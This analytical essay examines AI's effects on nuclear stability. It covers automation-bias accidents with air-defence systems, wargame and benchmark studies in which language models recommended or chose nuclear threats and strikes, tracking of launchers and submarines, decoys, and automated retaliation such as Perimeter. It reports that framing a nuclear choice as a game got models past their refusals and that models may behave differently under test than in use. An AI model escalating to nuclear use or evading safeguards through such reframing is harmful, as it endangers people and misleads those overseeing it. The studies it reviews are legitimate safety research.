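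The same features could make a crisis safer. Software could put the October exercise at the top of the page, or add "wait six hours" to every list of options. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) says that language models, the programs behind chatbots, can absorb more data than people can and produce ideas free of human bias or emotion. The claim about bias is doubtful, since these models learn from text that people wrote. The paper also acknowledges that leaders bargaining in a crisis often need to see the dispute as their opponent does, or to slow events down until tempers cool.

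### What armed forces use now

In June 2026 Scharre and Depp wrote that bringing AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work had continued on some nuclear projects, such as NC3 cyber security, but the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. They named support for intelligence analysis and planning in Iran as the most notable recent use of AI in a military operation.

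Few details are public. According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, the US military's Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, reportedly includes Anthropic's language model Claude. AI Frontiers reports that Iran used AI to track and target tankers and US helicopters, and that nothing has linked machine advice to the decision to go to war.

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it doesn't cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. A program that selects a target for a pilot is therefore outside the directive, even though a drone that selects its own target is covered.

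Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the campaign is a poor guide to how these tools would affect a nuclear crisis. In a war between nuclear-armed states, the same kind of program would rank targets among entangled nuclear and conventional forces, and planners relying on it would work at a similar pace.

### Trusting the machine too much, and misreading it

Two accidents with the Patriot, an American air-defence system, are the usual examples of automation bias in war. The Patriot tracks objects by radar, classifies them by computer, and can fire automatically or on an operator's command. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the display showed it flying straight at the battery.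 The Tornado did not answer the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft. The Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

The British defence ministry's 2004 accident summary, cited in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), lists several causes. The computer's criteria for identifying such a missile were very broad. The army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor link to anyone with a wider view. If they had held their fire, the Tornado's changing course would probably have led the computer to reclassify it.

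In early April another Patriot mistook a US Navy fighter for an Iraqi ballistic missile and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later observed that Patriot units operated largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust the software. It also noted that allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every hostile missile, even a very low rate of misclassification made it likely that Patriots would shoot down some allied aircraft. Early-warning sensors present the same base-rate problem, but Patriot crews had one minute to decide whether a target was hostile.

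On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Its Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them and had transmitted a military code. Navy investigators concluded that the equipment had worked, and attributed the error to stress and to the crew unconsciously distorting the data to fit the attack they expected. The crew's mistake was almost the reverse of misplaced trust in a machine, although the case is often cited alongside the Patriot as an example of it.

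The display gave the altitude as a number without indicating whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to compare readings during a gun battle to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. The airliner had taken off only seven minutes before the missiles hit it. The software was already right, so making it more accurate would not have saved the airliner, but an arrow next to the altitude showing the direction of change might have.

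Accidents show what can happen but not how often, because nobody investigates the cases where a crew trusted a machine and it was right. To study reliance on AI, Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment in which about 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. After their first answer, participants received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the AI system. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

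If officers behave the same way, a short training course could move them from healthy suspicion to misplaced confidence. But the participants were members of the public who risked nothing by being wrong, and their task, identifying aircraft, had a correct answer. Officers who ask a machine about a rival's intentions may never find out whether its answer was right, so they have less chance to learn when to trust it.

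### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

Since about 2024 researchers have also studied the advice itself, mostly by putting language models into wargames. In an early study by Rivera and colleagues, five models managed a simulated 14-day crisis by choosing among 27 actions. All five were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and found the models more aggressive. Both studies used models that are now obsolete. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* reran a wargame of the same design with two simple changes to how a user sets up the models, and reported much less escalation.

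*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most detailed recent simulation. In it, three models, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

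The models chose from 30 described actions. Payne had given each action a value that the models could not see. Eight concessions had negative values, and a return to the starting positions was worth 0. Conventional and diplomatic pressure ranged from 3 to 100. Nuclear actions started at 125 for a public hint that the weapons were under consideration, rose to 450 for the first battlefield strike, and ended at 1,000 for an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. After each turn, the side that had chosen the higher-valued action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two values. A lead of five points won the game.

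| Model | Reached 450 (battlefield nuclear use) | Reached 850 (threat to cities) | Reached 1,000 (all-out war) | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Each percentage is a share of 14, because each model played 12 games against the others and both sides of one game against itself. Payne labels the 450 level "tactical use", but the figures in that column probably overstate how often a model used a nuclear weapon, because they appear to count every action valued at 450 or more, including the two threats at 850 and 950, which involve no detonation.

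No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model took was the return to starting positions, which made up about 7 per cent of moves. Payne considers whether training has made surrender harder to learn than escalation, or whether the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the rules give concessions the lowest values on the list, so a side that concedes generally loses ground. The written scenarios also discouraged concessions, and in one the models read that backing down would set off a cascade of defections by their partners.

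Gemini was the only model that chose all-out war. The two all-out wars in GPT-5.2's row resulted from Payne's rule for accidents, under which any nuclear action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of moving one to three steps up the list. Only the side whose action had moved learned that this was unintended. In one game GPT-5.2 chose a final warning, at 950, and the rule raised it to 1,000. In the other it chose battlefield strikes, at 725, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the rule turned them into an attack on cities. Payne explains this in his main text but writes in several footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war.

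GPT-5.2 was also the model that changed most under time pressure. It reached the 450 level in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with one. When it was behind on the last turn of a contest over minerals, it called nuclear use extremely dangerous but wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat" and launched a nuclear strike. Payne concludes that a model which looks restrained in one setting may not be in another.

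The deadline may not explain the whole effect, because the games with deadlines also had more frightening stories. In one, the player's government faced violent overthrow and all options had to be considered. Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the two influences, but he reports that in earlier rounds without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 held back even when survival in the story depended on attacking first. This suggests that the deadline had some effect of its own.

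That story, called First Strike, resembles the threshold p > F/S with the values filled in. Each side read that the enemy was about to launch (high p), that whoever struck first would probably survive (low F), and that whoever hesitated faced annihilation (high S). Gemini launched an all-out attack by the fourth turn. In another game, Claude noticed that its briefing rated confidence in the intelligence as only "moderate with significant gaps", and warned that acting on it might cause the war it was trying to prevent. It opened by returning its forces to their starting positions, and a human adviser could hardly have done better on that turn. Claude eventually won.

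The models' forecasts were less useful when they mattered most. Claude's predictions were the most accurate on average, but in a game it was close to winning, it took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakening resolve and lost when GPT-5.2 threatened its cities. Gemini once wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike. It then predicted another threat, but the accident rule escalated GPT-5.2's action, which destroyed Gemini. A leader given such advice would have to decide whether to believe the warning or the forecast.

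### The same question asked five times

For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the data company Scale AI, wrote 151 short scenarios. About half concern escalation in a crisis, and the rest concern arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and, in the escalation scenarios, sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. They put each of the resulting 9,514 questions to eight models five times, which produced 380,560 responses.

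Every question cast the model as an adviser and asked it to pick one course of action. In the escalation scenarios it could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat or a nuclear attack. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for Zhipu AI's GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Every model recommended a nuclear attack in under 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

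A recommendation to threaten is not always reckless. In one scenario, China's conventional attacks have destroyed half of the US nuclear arsenal, and some officials want to respond with a high-yield nuclear strike. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected the strike as disproportionate and advised a nuclear threat to stop further attacks. Many human strategists might agree. Without human answers for comparison, Jensen and colleagues can rank models by how often they recommend threats but cannot determine which do so too often.

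The models' answers varied widely with the country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and about 10 per cent for the United States. The researchers decline to call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and Pakistan's threatens early use. By comparison, adding sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible strategic strike raised the rate by at most eight percentage points. For GPT-5.2, the only model in both studies, the increase was about four points.

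The most troubling result for a commander is that all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. Requiring all five to match is a strict test, however. A model that gave its most common answer 85 per cent of the time, independently on each occasion, would pass it on only 44 per cent of questions. At least four answers agreed on 67 per cent. The researchers also shuffled the order of the options on every run and let the models answer with some randomness, as chatbots normally do.

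Even so, on 24 per cent of the escalation questions a model recommended a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figure was 42 per cent. Two officers at different headquarters could each ask the same program the same question once and, without knowing it, receive answers on opposite sides of the nuclear threshold. A consistent model is not necessarily a cautious one. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers but also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

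The fixed list of options also influenced the results. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all subjects, most of the alternatives the models then proposed combined listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy with a threat held in reserve. A planner who asks a model to choose from a fixed list may therefore get an answer that the model would have qualified if the format had allowed it.

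### Why the two studies disagree

Payne found nuclear use in 64 to 86 per cent of games, while Jensen and colleagues found it in under 2 per cent of answers. Much of the gap comes from what they counted. Payne counted games in which a model reached the nuclear level at any point, and his games averaged about 16 turns. Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. If a model had an independent 2 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn, it would do so at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games.

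Payne's data allow a comparison per decision. The models made about 650 moves, and he lists 28 at 450 or above that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides' last moves in all 21 games were also at that level, the total would be 70, or about 11 per cent of moves. The true share is therefore between 4 and 11 per cent, including threats to cities. By this measure, the models in the simulation were several times more likely to use nuclear weapons than the models in the benchmark, not forty times.

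In Payne's paper, at least one side reached the 450 level in 95 per cent of games. This figure has already caused confusion, with AI Frontiers repeating the claim that language models reached for the nuclear trigger 95 per cent of the time.

The remaining difference probably has several causes. Payne's models faced an opponent that remembered their weakness, and the rules rewarded the more escalatory move. The penalty for nuclear war was also oddly small. A nuclear exchange wore down both sides' forces, but victory depended on territory, and the game counted the war as mutual destruction only if both sides chose the top action on the same turn. Jensen and colleagues' models gave a single piece of advice, with no score to win and no last turn. Within Payne's study, GPT-5.2 went from one game in six to eight in eight, so a change of setting could easily account for a gap of this size.

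How researchers present a question can determine whether a model answers it. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) found that several models refused when asked directly about launching a nuclear attack, but all nine in the study took part when the same choice was a move in an academic game. In that game, only one of the two countries has nuclear weapons, and launching them wins. Jensen and colleagues, who saw very few refusals in their own tests, report that Touchent also found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

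Neither set of numbers measures the chance that a military system would recommend a nuclear strike. Armed forces add their own instructions, documents and tools to a model, any of which could change its answers. Newer models may also behave differently, and models can behave differently under test than in use.

Above all, neither study measured how the advice affected people. In Payne's games a model's choice took effect at once, and in the benchmark nobody read the answers before making a decision. A commander might dismiss an aggressive recommendation, or might treat it as one extreme and choose a milder option that would have seemed rash before the advice. To find out, researchers would have to run the same crisis exercise with two groups of officers, give only one group the machine's advice, and compare their decisions. Jensen and colleagues recommend studying how people and models interact,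 and comparing the models' answers with those of experts. Until researchers test the effect on people, the link from machine advice to escalation rests on the older evidence about reliance, which comes from air defence and members of the public.

### Would a leader listen to a machine?

Some analysts think the danger this research describes will not arise. AI Frontiers argues that political leaders are seldom short of confidence in their own judgement, and would not let a machine choose a Supreme Court judge, let alone decide on a nuclear launch. Authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order the use of nuclear weapons. A democratic leader who proposed trusting AI with the decision would face a sceptical public. In the United States, only 3 per cent of people think information from AI should be trusted almost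 all of the time.

The article adds that armed forces have little need for AI in nuclear war. They use AI to find moving targets among thousands of objects and to check whether a strike succeeded, whereas nuclear weapons mostly have large, fixed targets that planners selected in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none that concerned nuclear decisions. The article also cites the pledges to keep humans in control, the lack of real attacks for AI to learn from, and the risk that an enemy could manipulate it. The last two also affect early-warning AI.

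The article is persuasive on the narrow point that it is hard to imagine a president launching missiles because a chatbot advised it, and the wargames do not make this more likely. But advice reaches a leader only after analysts write assessments, agencies combine them, planners draw up options, and an aide decides what fits into a ten-minute briefing. A machine can affect any of these steps without the leader knowing.

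A leader who never consults a machine could still be misled if several intelligence agencies rely on the same model. Suppose the leader puts the chance of an imminent attack at 10 per cent. An agency then reports that the rival is preparing to strike, and such a report is three times as likely if the rival is preparing as if it is not. The odds rise from 1 in 9 to 3 in 9, so the chance is now 25 per cent. Two more agencies report the same thing. If the three agencies reached their conclusions independently, the odds would be 27 to 9, or 75 per cent. But if they all relied on the same model's reading of the same data, the second and third reports add no evidence and the chance is still 25 per cent.

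In the earlier example of a government with good targeting, striking looked better than waiting once p passed 40 per cent. The leader's mistake about the three reports raises the estimate of p above that threshold, even though nobody has deferred to a machine. The leader has trusted three human advisers who appear to agree, which would be sensible in other circumstances.

This reply is stronger when deadlines are short. AI Frontiers itself notes that leaders tend to "lock in" on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, many of the most dangerous American options came up in the first days, and the president's advisers had time to discard them. If software drafts the first list of options and the crisis lasts an hour, the early ideas will come from the machine, and there may be no time for others. The argument about fixed targets is also weaker than it seems, because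 somebody has to select those targets in peacetime, and the Pentagon is adopting AI for planning, among other tasks.

The reply has weaknesses too. There is no public record of a machine-written assessment pushing a government towards nuclear use, and shared errors and hasty briefings in government long predate AI. Advisers also compete, so a rival agency has good reason to ask where an alarming figure came from. The influence of machine advice on a leader probably depends on whether anyone in the chain can still trace a claim to its source and has time to do so.

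The two sides disagree less than the article's title suggests. AI Frontiers rejects the idea of a machine that decides on nuclear war, but it lists misperception among the ways AI makes a war started by humans more likely. It reports that American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images online. The article's objection does not cover a leader who mistakes such an image for a photograph, because that leader has not handed the decision to a machine.

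## Tracking of nuclear forces, and the automated retaliation it can provoke

A government with reliable warning sensors and good advisers may still fear a first strike if it thinks a rival can find its missiles. States protect many of their missiles by moving them, either on mobile launchers, which are heavy lorries that can stop and fire from many places, or in nuclear-powered submarines. If AI helps a rival track these launchers and submarines, their owner may lose its second-strike capability, or believe it has lost it, and turn to faster and less careful ways of retaliating.

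### From a sighting to a strike

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to collect images and signals from the region where it operates, find the launcher in them, link successive sightings into a track, and get a weapon to it before it drives away. AI could speed up all of these steps. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes drones that constantly watch launchers while algorithms combine several sources of intelligence quickly enough to track the launchers in near-real time. Horowitz, a political scientist, directed the Pentagon's office for policy on emerging capabilities until 2024.

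Cloud hides launchers from ordinary cameras. Radar satellites can see through cloud, but each one passes overhead only briefly. Neither cameras nor radar can see into a tunnel, so the track breaks when a launcher enters one, and the software can only estimate whether the vehicle that comes out an hour later is the same one. Detection also has the same base-rate problem as early warning. If a region contains 100 launchers and 100,000 lorries, a classifier that mistakes one lorry in 1,000 for a launcher will produce 100 false targets alongside the real ones.

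The number of warheads needed to destroy a mobile launcher depends heavily on the delay between the last sighting and the weapon's arrival. After half an hour, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it was last seen. If one warhead destroys launchers within 2 kilometres, the attacker needs at least 100 to cover the whole circle. Faster software and a closer weapon might cut the delay to ten minutes, which would reduce the radius to under 7 kilometres and the number of warheads to about 11. Launchers mostly keep to roads, so the real numbers would be lower, but the area to search still grows much faster than the delay.

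An attacker also needs all four steps (collecting, detecting, tracking and striking) to work. If the steps succeed or fail independently, each must succeed about 97.4 per cent of the time for the attacker to destroy 90 per cent of the launchers, and about 99.75 per cent of the time to destroy 99 per cent. Horowitz points out that the attacker would have to track all the launchers at once, across a large country whose forces were trying to hide them. He thinks so much could go wrong that an attacker would probably hesitate.

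### Submarines and "transparent oceans"

Light and most radio waves travel only a short way through seawater, so navies look for submarines mainly by sound. Passive sonar picks up sound without sending out a pulse. A modern missile submarine can be quieter than the waves, ships and animals around it, and differences in temperature and pressure bend sound, so even a nearby sensor may not detect it. AI can help by recognising faint, regular patterns in the noise.

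If sound spread evenly in all directions, software that could recognise a signal half as strong would detect the same submarine from about 1.4 times as far away. Each sensor would then cover twice the area. This would be a real gain, but a navy that had needed 10,000 sensors to watch a stretch of sea would still need 5,000.

Sensors at a chokepoint, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could detect a submarine passing but not where it went afterwards. At 5 knots, it could be up to 220 kilometres away a day later, somewhere in an area larger than England. To keep following it, underwater drones would need to be quiet, have enough power to keep up for weeks, and be able to send back what they found, which is difficult under water. Horowitz cites a US Navy research project that tried to train software to outperform people at tracking, but he doubts that drones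 and sensors will make the oceans transparent enough to threaten missile submarines. Tracking even British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass known chokepoints, would require so many sensors that navies would first need better batteries and smaller electronics.

The most recent technical reviews are also sceptical. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar offers a real, though incremental, improvement. He concluded that none of these technologies poses a meaningful near-term threat to submarine forces that are survivable now. That conclusion is little help in judging the risk to a navy whose submarines are already easy to follow. Stefanick (2025) expects the new technology to protect missile submarines more than it threatens them, because geography and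 the properties of the sea make it hard to track one for long. A navy can also use the same drones and sensors to check whether its own submarines are being followed.

Other forecasts are more alarming. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020), in *Transparent Oceans*, warned that the task of countering detection might become insuperable. UK Defence Journal suggests that by the 2030s the oceans may be as transparent to sensors as the skies became to radar in the twentieth century. (The comparison is less frightening than it sounds, since radar also led to stealth aircraft.)

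Two former US officials disagreed on ChinaTalk about whether submarines can stay hidden. Chris McGuire said the United States could not count on hiding such large vessels even for the next five to ten years. He said they weigh millions of tons, but the largest displace only tens of thousands, and their noise matters more for sonar detection than their weight. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, did not think the oceans were close to becoming transparent, but he said even a 10 per cent increase in the risk to submarines might change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces.

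China is trying to make submarines easier to detect in some waters. *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* (Graham and Singer) describes a planned network across the western Pacific with five layers of sensors, from the seabed to space. Horowitz (2026) testified to a US congressional commission that the United States' largest advantage over China's navy is under water, but that China could build extensive sensor networks close to home. The German broadcaster DW reports that Western military experts doubt that a new Chinese AI detection system is an immediate threat.

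Much of the disagreement is about timing and location. McGuire is worried about submarines that the United States expects to operate for decades, while Sanchez's conclusion concerns the near term. For that period, his review is better evidence than an official's intuition. A sensor network near China's coast might also make those waters dangerous without exposing submarines in the open ocean. China's own submarines lack direct access to deep water. DW notes that control of Taiwan and the surrounding islands would provide it and make the submarines more credible as a second-strike force.

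### How many launchers survive?

Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and a rival attacks all of them at once. If the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, 10 survive on average. The chance that none survives is about 1 in 38,000, assuming that each launcher's fate is independent of the others'. If the attacker's chance rises to 99 per cent, one launcher survives on average, and the chance that none does is

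0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent.

An improvement from 90 to 99 per cent raises the chance of a perfect first strike from almost zero to more than one in three, though it may look modest in a procurement document.

Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the defender has systematically fooled the tracker, in which case the attack destroys only half of the launchers. The average number of survivors is then

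(0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 50) = 5.9.

The average number of surviving launchers has risen from one to about six, although six is not a likely result. Nine times out of ten about one launcher survives, and one time in ten about 50 do, perhaps with several warheads on each missile. Making the tracker more accurate in ordinary conditions barely helps the attacker. If the chance of destroying each launcher rose from 99 to 99.9 per cent when the tracker was working, the average would fall only from 5.9 to 5.1, because nearly all the expected survivors come from the case in which the defender has fooled the tracker.

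An attacker can easily overestimate how well its tracker will work in war. The tracker's peacetime record comes from launchers driving to and from exercises, whose crews have no reason to reveal their wartime decoys and routes. A leader who takes a 99 per cent success rate from that record would expect one launcher in 100 to survive, when 50 might. Horowitz thinks such errors are most likely while a technology is new, because people at first trust it more than they should. He warns that militaries might then take more risks in a crisis because they believe AI has given them an advantage in surveillance. Later, often after accidents, people may trust the technology too little, until experience teaches them what to expect of it. His model borrows from the "hype cycle" used in business, which he acknowledges not every technology follows.

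Wargames give some evidence of how people use such an advantage. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports on a series of games in which some players could exploit a cyber weakness in a rival's nuclear command system, and many of them did. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups that had the exploit launched a nuclear attack, although this alone does not show how far the exploit caused the attacks.

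The defender can make the opposite mistake. Suppose the tracker is poor and an attack would leave 50 launchers, more than enough to retaliate. A defender who believes the 99 per cent figure will plan as if only one would survive. That belief lowers its F/S threshold for striking first, whether or not the tracker works. The tracker's owner cannot easily reassure the defender. To prove that the tracker is weak, the owner would have to reveal how it works, and the defender might still suspect that the owner was hiding a better one.

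Soviet leaders seem to have frightened themselves in a similar way with VRYAN, a computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, its operators fed it selected data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggressiveness. The program's biased results contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union put nuclear forces on higher readiness in response to a NATO exercise.

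### AI can also help to hide

The case for AI-enabled tracking usually assumes that tracking improves while the forces being tracked stay the same. Geist, in *Deterrence under uncertainty*, argues that AI could have a huge impact on strategic stability even if it does not make retaliatory forces vulnerable. He describes "fog-of-war machines", which Karadeniz's (2025) review explains as deception systems that combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception. Geist also thinks that total awareness is out of reach because reasoning under uncertainty is fundamentally difficult. Lin's (2025) favourable review of the book is titled *More Data Is Not the Answer*. According to the summary of the argument in Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, better deception could allow nuclear deterrence to hold.

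Decoys could greatly increase the number of launchers that survive an attack. Suppose an attacker has 200 weapons, each with a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target. Against 100 launchers, it can fire two weapons at each, which leaves one survivor on average if the misses are independent. Suppose the defender then adds 400 decoys that the tracker cannot tell from real launchers. If the attacker fires one weapon at each of 200 objects chosen at random from the 500, it targets about 40 real launchers and destroys about 36, so about 64 survive.

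Real decoys would not work so well. An inflatable launcher has no crew and never needs fuel, and software that compares weeks of images might be able to detect this. Convincing decoys would need heat, radio traffic and plausible movements. These all cost money, although AI could help to generate the traffic and the movements.

Deception can also undermine deterrence. Decoys that fool a rival completely will save launchers in a war, but before the war they leave the rival confident that a first strike would work. To deter the attack, the defender needs the rival to suspect that some targets are fake, and might do well to let it discover a few. The same techniques could also make a crisis more dangerous, since anyone who can fake a launcher's signals may be able to fake preparations for an attack. Geist's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI will make nuclear forces visible,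 but a weaker reason to expect governments to feel safe.

### Conventional weapons that find nuclear ones

Entanglement is a problem even for a tracker meant only for conventional war, because the tracker can find a launcher without revealing what kind of warhead the missile carries. SIPRI gives the example of Russia's Iskander, which fires short-range missiles with either nuclear or conventional warheads. An army that hunts Iskanders to protect its airfields will also destroy launchers that Russia may be keeping for nuclear use. US stealth bombers likewise can carry nuclear weapons but also attack ships with conventional ones, and US early-warning satellites watch for both nuclear and conventional attacks.

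Vaddi described on ChinaTalk how AI might lead the United States to use conventional weapons against mobile nuclear launchers. If the intelligence is slightly out of date, American planners might need two or three nuclear warheads to be sure of destroying one launcher in a forest. A conventional weapon already circling nearby could destroy the launcher faster, and planners would no longer need to reserve a nuclear weapon for that target. Vaddi suggested that this could eventually allow a smaller American nuclear arsenal and help arms control.

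The launcher's owner would probably see it differently, because an enemy that can destroy nuclear launchers without using nuclear weapons may be more willing to try. Each time such weapons arrived in the region, the owner would also have to judge whether they were meant for its tanks or its nuclear deterrent. A purchase that reduced the number of American warheads could therefore make a Chinese or Russian government more nervous, an unforeseen effect in the sense used earlier. SIPRI expects the danger from entanglement to be greatest where AI leads both its user and the adversary to believe that an attack is more likely to succeed, and both can believe this even if the tracker doesn't work.

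### What a frightened government does

A government that fears for its launchers can send them out of their garrisons and its submarines out of port. This makes the force harder to destroy and gives leaders no reason to hurry. But dispersal looks much like preparation for an attack, and launchers on the road give trackers more to detect than launchers in a tunnel. The government can also raise the alert level by fitting warheads to missiles and keeping crews at their posts. It can then launch the missiles before an attack arrives, but there are more chances for an accident.

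Under launch on warning, a state fires as soon as its sensors indicate an attack, without waiting for the first explosion. It no longer needs its launchers to survive a first strike, but a false alarm can start a war by itself. Delegation, in which leaders authorise lower-ranking commanders to launch in certain circumstances, lets a state retaliate even if an attack kills its leaders or cuts their communications. It also increases the number of people who can start a nuclear war. Schwartz and Horowitz note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances, so the practice is not limited to dictatorships or weak states.

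Horowitz identifies another pressure towards launch on warning and delegation. If AI makes conventional war faster, leaders may fear losing before they can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. He adds that countries already plan for nuclear use after a conventional defeat, so this fear may make less difference than it seems to, except where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems that the enemy is attacking.

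Uncrewed vehicles are another option. A submarine with no crew could stay at sea for years, and an uncrewed bomber that refuelled in the air could stay up for weeks. Horowitz thinks this might give a country with few nuclear weapons a more reliable second strike, but nobody would be on board to notice if something was wrong. The US Air Force decided to keep a crew in its new B-21 bomber. Russia has announced the nuclear-armed Poseidon drone, although analysts dispute how close it is to deployment.

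The last option is to let a machine order retaliation. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI, because new weapons such as hypersonic missiles leave too little time to react to an attack on its command system. Few other writers agree. On ChinaTalk, McGuire responded to this kind of proposal by saying that the United States has planned extensively for an attack on its leaders and is confident that its forces would carry out an order, so automation would add substantial risk for minimal benefit.

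### Perimeter

The usual precedent for automated retaliation is Perimeter, a Soviet system also known as Dead Hand. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, somebody first had to turn it on. It then used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found one, it checked whether its communications link to the Soviet leadership was still active. If the link was down, the leaders were presumed dead, and the system transferred launch authority to an official in a protected bunker. According to most accounts, it could also fire communication rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit the launch order to the missile forces.

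In this version, the system determined who was allowed to launch, and an official in the bunker still had to make the decision. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore call it semi-autonomous, though it is often described in debates as a working doomsday machine. In an article of his own, Horowitz says there are disagreements about how Perimeter functioned and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it, but *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) states that Moscow did deploy it. The more cautious wording is safer, because much of the public information comes from later interviews with former Soviet officials.

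If the usual description is right, Perimeter may have been less dangerous than launch on warning. A false report of incoming missiles could not have triggered it, because it required signs of an actual explosion from sensors that worked on different physical principles. It also gave Soviet leaders a reason to wait during an uncertain alarm, since retaliation would follow even if the alarm was real and they died. Its weak point was the test of the communications link, because a conventional attack on entangled command posts could have cut that link. The explosion sensors would then have been the only remaining check before the official received authority to launch.

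A modern version might be more dangerous, particularly if it used a learned classifier to recognise an attack or dispensed with the official. Even a very reliable system would carry a risk for as long as it stayed on. If the chance of a false launch is 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in 30 years is

1 − 0.999³⁰ ≈ 3 per cent.

If two rivals each have an automated retaliation system with a 0.1 per cent annual risk of a false launch, the chance of at least one false launch over 30 years is nearly 6 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, a single system has a 26 per cent chance over the same period. These figures assume the same risk every year. A system that officers turn on only in a crisis would carry most of its risk in the weeks when its sensors and communications were under most strain.

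Such a system could still be worth having if it prevented enough attacks. Suppose a government faces a 0.2 per cent chance each year of a disarming strike, and automation would halve this by convincing the rival that retaliation was certain. That would remove 0.1 percentage points of risk, but the chance of a false launch would add 0.1 back, so the government would gain nothing. The rival would be the target of any false launch, so buying a tracker would have made it less safe, even if the tracker worked perfectly.

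### Automation as a threat

Perimeter was meant to deter an attack, but a state might also automate its weapons to coerce other states. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a rival that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be close to suicide. Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve. Schwartz and Horowitz reasoned that an automated launch system might work the same way, because a computer does not take into account whether an attack is suicidal unless somebody has programmed it to.

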